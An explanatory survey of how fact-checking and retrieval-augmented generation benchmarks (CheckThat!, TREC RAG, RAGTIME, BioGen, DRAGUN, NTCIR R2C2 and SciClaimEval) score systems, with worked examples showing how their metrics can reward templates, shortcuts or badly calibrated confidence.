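The sample claim in CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* shows how classifying claims as numerical can go wrong. It concerns a photograph, supposedly from a hacked account, of a named man with five other people, and it counts as numerical because it includes the number five.

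1. The model writes 15 traces, most of which observe that the evidence doesn't mention the photograph.
2. Nine traces end in "False" and six in "Conflicting".
3. The system selects "False" as its verdict.
4. The correct label is "Conflicting", so the system is wrong.

The traces give nearly the same account of the evidence but different verdicts when evidence is missing, because the task has no verdict for that case, only True, False and Conflicting.

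Half of a team's score is macro F1 for the verdicts, and the other half is Recall@5, the share of the useful traces that the verifier ranks in the top five. In this example, six of the 15 traces end in the right verdict. A verifier that ranked five of them in the top five would score 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and one that ranked only one there would score 0.17. If all 15 traces had been right, no ranking could have scored above 0.33, so a low Recall@5 is hard to interpret without knowing how many traces were right.

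The organisers present the ranking as a test of reasoning quality, but they count a trace as useful if it leads to the correct verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026) trained their verifiers on that basis in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*. A trace that found no evidence about the photograph but correctly guessed "Conflicting" would count as useful, so the measure still rewards right answers reached for bad reasons.

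Their best English system had a macro F1 of 0.59 and a Recall@5 of 0.25. A simpler system, which adds up the trace scores for each verdict, had an F1 of 0.88 for false claims, 0.70 for true ones and only 0.18 for conflicting ones. In Arabic their macro F1 was 0.85, but the Arabic test set had no conflicting claims. Leaving that class out would raise the simpler English system's average F1 from 0.59 to 0.79, so its absence in Arabic may explain most of the gap between the languages.

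### Writing the article

In the third task of CheckThat! 2026, systems received a claim, its verdict and the evidence documents, and wrote a full fact-checking article with citations. According to *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the article should give background to the claim, discuss the evidence and state the verdict. Because systems are given the verdict, the task tests how well they explain a conclusion, not whether they can reach one.

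The score is the average of four measures. One compares the article with a human-written one, two check whether the cited documents support the sentences that cite them, and the last is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites. Galat and Rizoiu (2026, *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*) came second of 11 teams with a score of 0.484, 0.062 behind the winner.

Galat and Rizoiu's entry is hardly an article, since a template builds it by taking one sentence from each document and putting "According to" and the website's name in front of it. When they had small open language models write the whole article instead, the score fell by 0.026 with one model and 0.070 with a larger one. They also ran the scorer's own citation judge, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, on their sentences beforehand and tried to replace any it rejected.

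A list of approved quotations can therefore score higher than connected prose. This is a serious weakness in the measure, because Struß and colleagues value these articles for showing readers how the facts lead to the verdict. The original plan included a separate comparison of writing quality, judged by an LLM, which might have penalised the template.

### Claims in scientific papers

NTCIR's RITE-VAL task, part of its eleventh round in 2014, grew out of research on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In the fact-validation part of the task, systems received a statement and searched sources such as Wikipedia and textbooks for passages that entailed it. Many of the statements came from Japanese university entrance exams. These statements are convenient for testing because they have official answers, but examiners write them to be clearly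 right or wrong.

SciClaimEval is part of the current round of NTCIR. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Annotators checked each sentence against the table or figure it discusses. If the evidence supported the claim, they altered the evidence so that it no longer did, for example by changing a number or swapping two labels in a legend.

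Earlier collections usually altered the claim. That can leave clues in the wording, such as an added "not", which a model learns to spot without reading the evidence. SciClaimEval keeps the claim the same and alters the table, so a "refuted" claim may be true of the real experiment. The task therefore measures whether a system can tell if the evidence supports a claim, and a high score does not show that the system can recognise bad science.

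In the main subtask, systems decide whether a table or figure supports a claim. The ranking uses pair accuracy, which credits a system only if it judges both the original and the altered evidence correctly. Two of the 14 teams reached 98.1 per cent, one of them with people reviewing some answers. Both compared the two versions, knowing that if one supported the claim, the other did not. All the top six teams used this shortcut. The best team that judged each version separately reached 73.8 per cent.

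A peer reviewer has only one version of a table, so the lower score is more useful. Without the shortcut, one of the leading teams got 74.4 per cent on the development data with Claude Fable 5 and 70.2 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, though newer models from both companies may do better. Ho and colleagues call the shortcut a clear shortcoming of their design and plan to remove it. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models earlier on the same collection, found that figures were particularly hard for them and that the best model scored well below people.

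### Where the labels come from

CheckThat! takes its numerical claims from fact-checking organisations, 45 of them for the main English dataset. The answer counted as correct is the verdict an organisation published, converted into True, False or Conflicting. Fact-checkers are usually careful, but when they make a mistake, a system that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

The conversion can also go wrong because organisations use different ratings. Snopes, whose checks appear in the 2026 article task, rates some claims "Mixture" and others "Correct Attribution". "Correct Attribution" means that the person said the words, whether or not they are true. Galat and Rizoiu estimate that these two ratings make up about 12 per cent of the test data. If someone converted "Correct Attribution" to "True" and dropped the words "she said" from the claim, the answer key would label whatever she said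 as true.

Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that look doubtful and matter to the public, so the data contain few of the dull, true statements that make up much of an assistant's output. A system tuned on such data might too often flag ordinary facts as doubtful.

### Dates, wording and later evidence

"Unemployment is at its lowest for ten years" can be true in March and false in June, so a verdict on it needs a date. The wording of a claim matters as much as its date. Alam and colleagues cite a post claiming that the US Centers for Disease Control "quietly deletes 6,000 COVID vaccine deaths from its website". The post exaggerates a clerical correction, and a system that only confirmed the number would miss what is misleading. SciClaimEval's annotators put claims that rely on phrases like "large margin" into a separate category, because a table can't show what counts as large.

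Scores on old claims probably overstate how well systems would handle new ones, because systems can use evidence written after the claim appeared. The organisers of the 2025 numerical task collected evidence through search engines and left out fact-checking websites so that systems could not copy the verdict. That filter doesn't exclude a newspaper article reporting the fact-check a day later, and a language model may have read the fact-check itself during training. Someone who sees a false claim on the day it appears has neither source. Struß and colleagues note that evidence against a false claim may not exist at all. Restricting the evidence to what existed when the claim appeared would make the test fairer, though it would not remove what a model had already learned.

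### An assistant's own statements

A high score on these tasks shows that a system can judge claims that someone else has selected, usually with the evidence provided. To check an assistant's answer in the same way, someone first has to split it into claims, and those claims will not include anything the answer wrongly leaves out. An assistant that judges claims well when asked may still not check its own answers.

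Numbers need a further check because an assistant can copy a figure correctly but attach it to the wrong year or company. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions about company filings, tests separately whether the digits match the source, whether the number refers to what the claim states, and whether an authoritative source backs both. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) similarly checks papers written by AI research agents for numbers that appear in the results but belong to a different result from the one the paper describes. Its checker also repeats each search with a decoy number to estimate how often matches occur by chance.

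## Testing generated answers against sources

A written answer can leave out a fact the reader needs, or state something that its sources do not contain. TREC's tracks on generated answers score these faults separately, measuring relevance by counting nuggets, the short facts that a good answer should contain, and support by checking whether the cited sources back the sentences that cite them. Few systems do well on both. In the main track of 2025, the run with the best-supported answers fully expressed only 6 per cent of the essential facts. An answer with a high support score can still be false, because a sentence that accurately repeats a false source gets full marks for support.

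### The RAG track step by step

Nuggets come from research on automatic summaries. People who summarise the same articles choose different facts, so a program's summary can differ from one person's without being worse. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. Their method breaks several human summaries into short facts and gives more weight to facts that appear in more of the summaries.

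TREC's RAG track applies the idea to answers with citations. Its first edition, in 2024, used queries of a few keywords. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers switched to 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences for 2025. One narrative covers the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and how equipment and training change the popularity of different sports. A program wrote the narratives from clusters of related searches like "Are professional athletes overpaid?"

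The guidelines from TREC (2025) limit each answer to 400 words. Teams split the answer into sentences and list the citations for each one, strongest first. The citations must point to MS MARCO V2.1, a fixed collection of web text that TREC distributes as 113,520,750 segments. Each segment is ten sentences long and overlaps the next by five. A citation therefore points to roughly a paragraph, which is easier to check than a whole page.

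Teams could enter four tasks. In the retrieval task (46 runs), they returned a ranked list of 100 segments per narrative. In augmented generation (25 runs), they wrote answers from a ranked list supplied by the organisers, so that score differences would reflect the writing rather than the searching. The full RAG task (51 runs) combined searching and writing. In a new task (36 runs), systems graded the relevance of segments.

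Scoring an answer takes six steps in the most manual version:

1. Assessors grade segments from 0 to 4, mostly by how many parts of the narrative they address.
2. Several LLMs extract short facts from every segment graded 1 or higher, and one of them merges the results.
3. The software labels a nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
4. NIST assessors edit the nuggets. They rewrite unclear ones, split complicated ones and correct the labels.
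5. Assessors record whether the answer expresses each nugget fully, partly or not at all.
6. Assessors compare each sentence with the first segment it cites, and grade it as fully supported, partly supported or not supported.

TREC confusingly uses the word "support" for the grades in both of the last two steps. Step 5 compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain, while step 6 compares it with its sources.

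### Scoring a short answer by hand

The basic nugget score, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) defines it, is:

Nugget recall = nuggets the answer contains ÷ all nuggets on the list

The RAG track's main score is stricter. It counts only vital nuggets, and only those the answer expresses in full:

Strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully expressed ÷ all vital nuggets

For support, a sentence earns 1 point if its source fully backs it, 0.5 if the source backs part of it and 0 otherwise:

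Support precision = total points ÷ number of citations judged

Support recall = total points ÷ number of sentences in the answer

Suppose that the list for the question about antibiotics and colds has three vital nuggets: antibiotics do not work on colds, viruses cause colds, and most colds clear up within two weeks. It also has two okay nuggets, which are that antibiotics can have side effects and that a doctor may prescribe them if a bacterial infection follows. Here is an invented answer:

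| Sentence | First citation | Support | Nugget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do not help against a cold. | Health service page that says so | Full (1) | Vital, fully expressed |
| Viruses cause colds, and more than 200 types can do it. | History of penicillin that mentions viruses but gives no number | Partial (0.5) | Vital, fully expressed |
| Antibiotics can cause diarrhoea. | Opening hours of a pharmacy | None (0) | Okay, fully expressed |
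| Colds get better in the end. | No citation | None (0) | Vital, partly expressed |

The answer fully expresses three of the five nuggets, so nugget recall is 0.6. It fully expresses two of the three vital ones, so strict vital recall is 0.67. Support precision is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5, and support recall is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.38. Every sentence in the answer is true, but the support scores are low because a reader could not confirm most of it from the citations.

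Because assessors judge one citation per sentence, the two support scores differ only if some sentences have no citation. For many runs in 2025 they are identical. Judging one citation saves a lot of work, but it puts sentences that combine sources at a disadvantage, even though combining sources is one of the main reasons to use RAG. If one page says that antibiotics do not help against colds and another says that they can help against a bacterial sinus infection, a sentence that states both facts and cites both pages will probably get only half credit.

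Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate the three grades with sentences about sport, checked against the same web page. One sentence says that the societal impact of sport "is multi-faceted" and then lists the subjects in the question. It gets full support. A sentence about Jackie Robinson, who broke the colour bar in baseball, gets partial support because it also makes claims about racial inequality today. A sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training and sponsorship gets no support because the page does not mention the pandemic. The pandemic did disrupt training, so this unsupported sentence may well be the most informative of the three, even though the sentence that says the least got full support.

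### Results of the RAG track

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) covers the first use of AutoNuggetizer, the software that extracts and matches nuggets. The results mattered mainly for choosing the measure, as the organisers found strict vital recall the most suitable nugget score and kept it for 2025.

In 2025, assessors scored 20 runs for nuggets entirely by hand on 22 narratives, and graded support on 17. The table shows six of these runs, with support precision and recall in one column because they are equal for all six.

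| Run | Strict vital recall | Parts of the narrative covered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The run that scored best on nuggets covered 70 per cent of the parts of the narratives but only 39 per cent of the vital facts. A part counts as covered if the answer fully expresses one of its nuggets, so this suggests that the run's answers touched on most of the question without saying enough about each part, which is partly unavoidable in 400 words.

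No run did well on both scores. Four of the 20 had support above 0.5, but none of those expressed more than 21 per cent of the vital nuggets. The two IDACCS runs come from the same team, which seems to have given up coverage to gain support. Judging by its name, the run with the best support used no language model. If it copied sentences from the segments, that would explain its high score, because a copied sentence nearly always agrees with its source. The template of quotations that did well in CheckThat!'s article task benefited from the same effect.

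A low support score doesn't mean that an answer is false. The run uema2lab_base expressed 27 per cent of the vital nuggets, a higher share than half of the 20 runs did, but its citations backed almost none of its sentences. The system most likely attached the wrong citations to reasonable text, which is still a serious fault for a reader who wants to check the answer.

Retrieval was the stronger half of the track. The best run had an nDCG of 0.69 over the top 30 segments, compared with 0.35 for BM25. But finding good material is not enough, because the systems that write the answers leave out much of it.

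### RAGTIME: reports from news in four languages

RAGTIME, another TREC track, tests longer reports that draw on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. It replaced NeuCLIR, whose pilot reports each used documents in a single language (*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, 2025). RAGTIME's collection has just over a million articles in each language, from August 2021 to July 2024. Thirteen teams and the organisers submitted 125 runs for the track's three tasks (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

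Each request describes the person who wants the report as well as the subject. In one example, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants to know theories of how the Incas built Machu Picchu. NIST assessors who could read the articles' languages marked useful passages, translated the important facts into English and turned them into nuggets, about 16 per request.

A RAGTIME nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers. Mayfield and colleagues, who designed the scoring method, point out that if "June" is an acceptable answer and the event happened on 26 June, the list must also include "26 June". Otherwise a scorer cannot distinguish that correct answer from a wrong one such as "12 June".

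RAGTIME has two main scores. Sentence support is the share of sentences whose citations all fully support them. Partial support does not count. Nugget coverage is the share of nuggets that the report expresses in a supported sentence. The answer about colds scores much lower under these rules. Only its first sentence has full support, so sentence support is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. The facts about viruses and side effects no longer count because the sentences stating them lack full support, so coverage falls from three of the five nuggets to one, or 0.2.

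The scores were low, partly because of this strictness. On reports of up to 2,000 characters, the best nugget coverage was 0.232 and the best sentence support was 0.643, from different runs. A simple system entered by the organisers nearly matched the best coverage, with 0.227, and scored 0.550 on sentence support.

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is fast becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. The scores from human assessors provide little evidence for this, since more than a third of the sentences in even the best run lacked full support. The conclusion fits the automatic scores better, as an LLM judge gave the same run 0.934. However, the human figure may be somewhat too low, because an error in distributing the work left about a third of the sentence–citation pairs without a human grade, and the LLM that graded them instead was very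 strict.

The published F1 scores should also be read with caution. F1 should be the harmonic mean of sentence support and nugget coverage, which is about 0.32 for the organisers' run. Averaging over the requests would lower this a little, but the reported figure is 0.145. The other runs' F1 scores from human judgements are also slightly under half of what their components imply, while those from automatic judgements are close to the expected values. The most likely cause is a missing factor of 2 in the formula. This would not change the order of the runs, but it would make the affected scores about half what they should be.

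Software scored the reports of up to 10,000 characters because they were too long for human assessors to read. Nugget coverage was 0.644, compared with 0.500 when the same software scored the short reports. Higher coverage is expected when systems can write five times as much.

For 2026, the organisers planned to replace Arabic with Spanish and drop the English-only version of the task. They also planned a new task in which systems list the questions a report should answer, and assessors count how many match the nuggets. This would show whether a report omits a fact because the system did not identify the question it answers or because the system failed to find the fact.

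### SimpleText: additions to a single source

SimpleText is a CLEF lab on rewriting scientific text for ordinary readers. One of its 2025 tasks required systems to identify content in simplified text that was not in the original abstract, classify distortions of the original, and try to avoid both in their own output.

Simplifying an abstract is the purest test of faithfulness in this group, because there is one source and no searching. Even here, added content is not always a fault. A good simplification of an abstract about antibiotics might explain that they are medicines that act on bacteria. This is true and helps the reader, but the abstract may not say it because it was written for doctors. If the abstract reports a result that later turned out to be wrong, a faithful simplification will repeat the error.

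### A perfect score for a false answer

The same thing can happen in the RAG track with the blog post that credits antibiotics with curing a cold. If the post contains two claims, that antibiotics cure colds and that people recover within two days of taking them, a system could write one sentence for each claim and cite the post after both. Each sentence would get 1 point, so support precision and recall would both be 2 ÷ 2, or 1. The answer would also get a perfect score for sentence support under RAGTIME's stricter rules.

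Nuggets would not necessarily catch the problem, because they come from the same collection. The post is relevant, so the software could extract both of its claims as vital nuggets. Suppose it also extracts two from the health service page: antibiotics do not work on colds, and viruses cause colds. The scores for four possible answers would be:

| Answer | Support recall | Strict vital recall | Is it true? |
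|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the blog post and cites it | 1 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Repeats the health service page and cites it | 1 | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Repeats the health service page without citations | 0 | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Repeats both pages and cites both | 1 | 4 of 4 | It contradicts itself |

The first and second answers receive the same scores, and the self-contradicting answer scores higher than both. In practice a NIST assessor would probably notice two nuggets that contradict each other, and might delete the false one. But Upadhyay and colleagues describe editing for clarity, length and importance, and do not mention checking whether nuggets are true. If the collection contained only the blog post, the assessor would see no contradiction.

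False sources are a realistic problem in a collection of ordinary web pages. In TREC's 2021 health track, plain keyword search produced results slightly closer to the ideal ranking of harmful pages than to the ideal ranking of helpful ones. The RAG track does not grade the credibility of its sources. One segment that Upadhyay and colleagues use to illustrate a relevant document contains an advertisement for an essay-writing service.

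### BioGen: medical answers and evidence against them

The BioGen track reduces the problem by using better sources. Its systems answer medical questions from 26.8 million abstracts in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. Fifteen teams submitted 87 runs for the track's two tasks (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*). PubMed contains many studies that later work has contradicted, so the organisers also had systems look for evidence against an answer.

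In the first task, called grounding, systems received 194 sentences from answers to 40 questions, along with papers already known to support each sentence. For each sentence, they had to find up to three more supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones. The rules, set out in *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), give priority to the contradicting papers. One sample sentence says that stress management, "or interacting with dogs for an hour", can lower cortisol, a stress hormone. A reader would benefit from knowing about a trial that found no such effect.

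Experts graded 244 abstracts for ten of the questions. The scores below are percentages. Precision is the share of a system's papers that support or contradict the sentence, counting partial support as support. The recall score is lenient, giving a sentence full marks if the system found at least one correct paper.

| Score from experts | Supporting papers | Contradicting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Best precision | 68.3 | 8.3 |
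| Precision of the organisers' baseline | 55 | 8.3 |
| Best recall | Not given as a number | 10 |

No team beat the organisers' baseline at finding contradictions. Automatic scoring of all the runs showed the same weakness, with a best F1 of 67.7 for finding support and 15.7 for finding contradictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the systems, and they are surely partly right, since keyword search is poor at distinguishing a claim from its denial.

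But the measure may also make the systems look worse than they are. As Gupta and colleagues write the formula, a sentence scores zero for contradiction if the system finds no contradicting paper, even when none exists. Another sample sentence says that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis, which probably no paper disputes. A perfect system would return nothing for that sentence and get no credit, so the highest possible score could be well below 100. Reporting how many sentences had a contradicting paper would make the results much easier to interpret.

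In the second task, called reference attribution, systems wrote answers of up to 250 words to 30 questions based on requests the public had sent to the library. Every sentence needed one to three citations. The organisers' sample answer states that most studies link enlarged tonsils and adenoids to certain misaligned bites in children, then adds that another study found tonsil size was not a risk factor, with a citation for each claim.

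Experts fully assessed 17 runs, including the baseline. They judged an answer acceptable if it at least partly answered the question, and they also counted inappropriate or potentially harmful sentences. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Run | Acceptable answers | Citations that back their sentence | Harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 100 | 92.4 | 3.1 |
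| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 85.5 | 0 |
| hltcoe-multiagt, Llama 70B (second run) | 100 | 73.0 | 4.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | 86.7 | 45.0 | 1.4 |
| uniud, Llama 3.1 8B (third run) | 93.3 | 22.6 | 0 |

BioGen calls the share of acceptable answers "accuracy", but that name overstates what the score measures. Nine of the 17 runs scored 100 per cent, and all of those except the DeepSeek-R1 run produced some harmful sentences.

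Support was also a poor predictor of harm. The run with the best citations had harmful sentences, while the run with the worst had none. Experts considered 69 per cent of the sentences in the worst-cited run necessary, the second-highest share of all, despite its poor references. Across the 17 runs, the correlation between support and harm is about 0.4, so the better-supported runs had slightly more harmful sentences, if anything. That could easily be chance with so few runs, several from the same teams, but the figures give no reason to think that better citations made these answers safer.

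Between 1 and 7 per cent of citations pointed to a paper that contradicted the sentence it was meant to support. A reader who sees such a link but doesn't follow it will miss the contradiction and trust the sentence more than it deserves. Audits have found citation errors in commercial assistants too.

### Truth or faithfulness to a collection

| Score | What judges compare | What a perfect score would show |
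|---|---|---|
| RAG, nuggets | The answer and facts taken from the collection | The answer contains the facts that assessors consider essential |
| RAG, support | Each sentence and the first segment it cites | The answer reports those segments faithfully |
| RAGTIME, sentence support | Each sentence and every article it cites | The report is faithful to the news articles |
| SimpleText, added content | A simplified text and its source | The system can tell what the source does not contain |
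| BioGen, grounding | A sentence and the research for and against it | The system finds evidence on both sides |
| BioGen, harm | Each sentence and an expert's judgement | The experts saw nothing harmful |

None of these scores tests truth directly. All except BioGen's test whether a system's answers are faithful to a document collection. BioGen comes closest to testing truth, because its experts can object to a sentence even when it has a good citation, and its systems have to look for evidence that the sentence is wrong.

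Mayfield and colleagues state that documents in their method "are assumed to be truthful", as in most retrieval experiments, and they treat checking the documents as a separate problem. They restrict citations to a fixed collection so that researchers can compare systems across studies and over time. They also want to penalise any statement the collection does not support, whether it is false or merely unconfirmed, because a reader cannot tell the difference without a source.

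They treat nuggets as opinions too, because two competent people would choose different facts for the same report. Insisting on one correct list would make agreement almost impossible, so they advise against penalising a sentence that accurately reflects its citation but matches no nugget.

BioGen's organisers require references for a more ambitious purpose, which is to reduce the false statements that language models make when answering medical questions. This is plausible for claims that a model invents, since they will often have no source, but it cannot work for claims that the model copies from a bad study.

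Testing faithfulness is a sensible choice for an evaluation campaign with limited money. An assessor can compare a sentence with a paragraph about medicine, sport or Machu Picchu without expertise in those subjects, whereas judging truth would need a specialist for each one. But people can describe the results in ways that claim more than the test measures. NIST's *Overview* of the RAG track says that the track aims to help systems produce "relevant, accurate, updated" content, but its support score would not fall if every cited page were ten years out of date.

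Organisers could add a direct test of truth with fairly little work by reusing questions with known answers. TREC's health track produced topics such as whether ice helps a burn, each with an answer key. Systems could write cited answers to these questions, and organisers could check each conclusion against the key to measure how often a well-supported answer is false.

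## Testing consistency, stated confidence, fairness and help for readers

An assistant that is right about antibiotics and colds may answer just as confidently when it is wrong about something else. It may also give different advice when someone rewords the question, or slip an advertisement for cough sweets into its answer. Scores for relevance, support and truth do not measure these faults, so TREC, NTCIR and CLEF have set separate tasks for them. Systems have done poorly on several. The average report in TREC's task on assessing news conveyed about 9 per cent of what assessors thought a reader should know, and one of the more accurate systems in NTCIR's confidence task gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 65 per cent. Some of the measures also reward behaviour that would not help a reader.

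### Helping readers to assess the news

Professional fact-checkers spend little time studying a doubtful page. They leave it to find out who publishes the site, trace its claims to their origin and compare other coverage, a habit known as lateral reading. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, cites a study in which fact-checkers were faster and more accurate than historians and university students, who mostly looked for signs of credibility on the page. Those readers might be impressed by a blogger's photo in a white coat, without looking up the blogger as a fact-checker would.

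The track tested whether software could suggest what readers should look up. For each of 50 news articles, systems wrote ten questions a reader should ask, most important first. Each question had to make sense without the article and should be answerable from a single web page. As an example, the organisers wrote ten questions about a New York Times column in which Bret Stephens argued that mask mandates had not worked against COVID-19. One was about his political leanings, and another was about the evidence that masks protect against respiratory illness. A reader who looked up the answers would probably learn that the medical review behind the column was inconclusive on whether encouraging people to wear masks had worked.

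NIST's assessors graded each question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent), and reserved the top two grades for questions whose answers could change a reader's mind about the article. Each run's score was its nDCG, measured against an ideal list of ten excellent questions. The best run, which used GPT-4o, scored 0.735. GPT-4, given little more than the assessors' instructions, scored 0.528, or 0.577 when the instructions included the Stephens example.

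Systems had to produce ten questions for every article, which was harder for articles from very credible sources, such as those explaining science, because they give a reader less to question. Zhang and colleagues responded by planning more contentious articles for the following year. That suits the task but doesn't address the risk that ten pointed questions about a sound article could make a reader distrust it for no good reason.

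In the track's other task, systems searched for web pages that answer such questions. The best run had an nDCG of 0.700 over ten results, compared with 0.511 for a keyword baseline. Some searches failed because the question lacked context. For example, keyword search failed on "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?", but the organisers' system found at least six very useful pages after adding terms from the article, such as the name Gabby Petito.

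In 2025 the track became DRAGUN (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News). Systems still wrote ten questions, but the main task was now to write a report of up to 250 words on what a reader should know to judge an article's trustworthiness, citing the web collection that the RAG track uses. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how assessors built the answer key. For each of 30 articles, three assessors separately researched the publisher, the author, the main claims and the wider context on the open web. One of them then merged the results into a rubric of at most ten questions with short answers. Each question got 4 points if a reader has to know the answer, 2 if it is good to know and 1 if it is nice to know.

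Assessors then checked whether a report conveyed each answer fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0):

Report score = Σ (points for a question × average credit for its answers) ÷ Σ points

Suppose a rubric for the blog post about colds has questions about the medical evidence (4 points), the author's identity (2 points) and the publication date (1 point). A report that fully conveys the evidence, gives half of the answer about the author and omits the date would score (4 + 1 + 0) ÷ 7, or 0.71. An answer that the report contradicts earns nothing and also counts towards a separate contradiction score.

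This method avoids a weakness of the RAG track, where the facts on the checklist come from the same pages that systems retrieve. DRAGUN's assessors searched outside the collection, so a report that repeated the blog post's claim would contradict the rubric instead of earning credit. However, the collection may not contain some of the answers.

Teams submitted 28 runs. Across all their reports, assessors found 5.0 per cent of the rubric answers in full and 7.8 per cent in part. The reports contradicted 0.8 per cent and left out the other 86.4 per cent. With half credit for partial matches, they covered about 9 per cent of the answers, before weighting by importance. The word limit partly explains the low coverage, because a rubric has 18 answers on average, which leaves about 14 words for each. But even the best report on an article missed facts that other teams' reports contained.

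Contradictions were rare mainly because the reports covered so little. Of the answers that the reports did address, about 6 per cent were contradictions, and a reader would not know which ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless do not consider contradictions a major issue.

DRAGUN's organisers chose not to give a verdict on the article. A label of "true" or "false" cannot show how news misleads without containing a false sentence, for instance by leaving something out or relying on a poor source. They also object to verdicts on principle, since the track aims, according to TREC's guidelines, to help readers form their own judgements "rather than dictating conclusions".

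This seems right for most political news, but less so for settled questions. If an article claims that antibiotics cure colds, readers should be told plainly that they don't. The neutrality is also incomplete. One rubric describes The Verge, a technology site, as "left-center" with high credibility, a rating the assessors took from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A system that follows this rubric avoids judging the article but still repeats that website's judgment of the publisher.

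DRAGUN fits the EU requirement of human agency, since the expert group wanted people to make their own informed decisions. But no readers took part in the evaluation, so the scores do not measure whether the reports help people judge articles better. The assessors also did not grade whether the cited pages support the reports' sentences.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Few people will check every answer, so it helps if a system warns them when it may be wrong. *Reliable Decision‑Making via Calibration‑Oriented Retrieval‑Augmented Generation* (2024) cites research in which users relied heavily on a model's highly confident answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Sakai and colleagues give an example from July 2025, when Microsoft Copilot named the wrong conference and put its confidence at 94 per cent.

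In their NTCIR task, R2C2 (RAG Responses: Confident and Correct?), systems attach a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each answer about films. The main measure is the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR). With confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it works like this:

Rᵤ = average confidence in the correct answers

Rₒ = 1 − average confidence in the wrong answers

HMR = 2 × Rᵤ × Rₒ ÷ (Rᵤ + Rₒ)

A low Rᵤ means the system is underconfident, and a low Rₒ means it is overconfident. In this invented example, two assistants answer the same five questions, and each gets three right.

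| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct answers | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average confidence | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rᵤ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rₒ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| HMR | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Assistant B is perfectly calibrated because it is right 60 per cent of the time, as it claims. Assistant A is overconfident on average, but it has a higher HMR than B because it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but its HMR is only 0.095.

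So HMR mainly measures whether a system can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, which helps a reader decide which answers to check. Calibration is a different property, and an evaluation of health advice should report both.

R2C2's organisers scored 25 answer runs on 64 questions. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came sixth for accuracy but thirteenth for HMR. It made three or four attempts at each question and based its confidence on how many passages supported an answer. The team later tried other ways of setting the confidence in unofficial experiments, which are shown in the last three rows of the table.

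| Basis for the confidence score | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of passages that back the answer | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| The language model's own rating | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Length of the longest stretch of reasoning | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Agreement between separate attempts | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

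The language model was poor at recognizing its own mistakes. Agreement across attempts worked best, probably because a model is unlikely to make the same random slip twice. It would work less well for a popular myth, which a model might repeat on every attempt. The team also designed its new rules using the same 64 questions it tested them on, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

The row on reasoning length shows a serious problem with HMR. The rule set the confidence to 100 if the model's longest stretch of reasoning was shorter than the median for all questions, and to 0 otherwise. The reported scores imply that 31 answers got a confidence of 0 and that 26 of those were correct. A reader who trusted the ratings would have discarded those 26 correct answers, but HMR was still well above the official run's.

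HMR also depends on very few answers when a system is accurate. The official run in the table contained only five wrong answers. For a question about the food associated with Hannibal Lecter, the answer was "fava beans", with full confidence, but the key had "Liver with Chianti". Changing the confidence of that one answer to 0 would have raised the run's HMR from 0.49 to 0.66.

A system can even get a perfect HMR by answering every question wrongly with zero confidence. Knafou and colleagues report that six of the twelve runs ranked above theirs answered fewer than 70 per cent of the questions correctly. They propose multiplying HMR by accuracy, which would remove the reward for being wrong. This change would not discourage extreme confidence scores, since the rule based on reasoning length would still score 0.60, against 0.45 for the official run.

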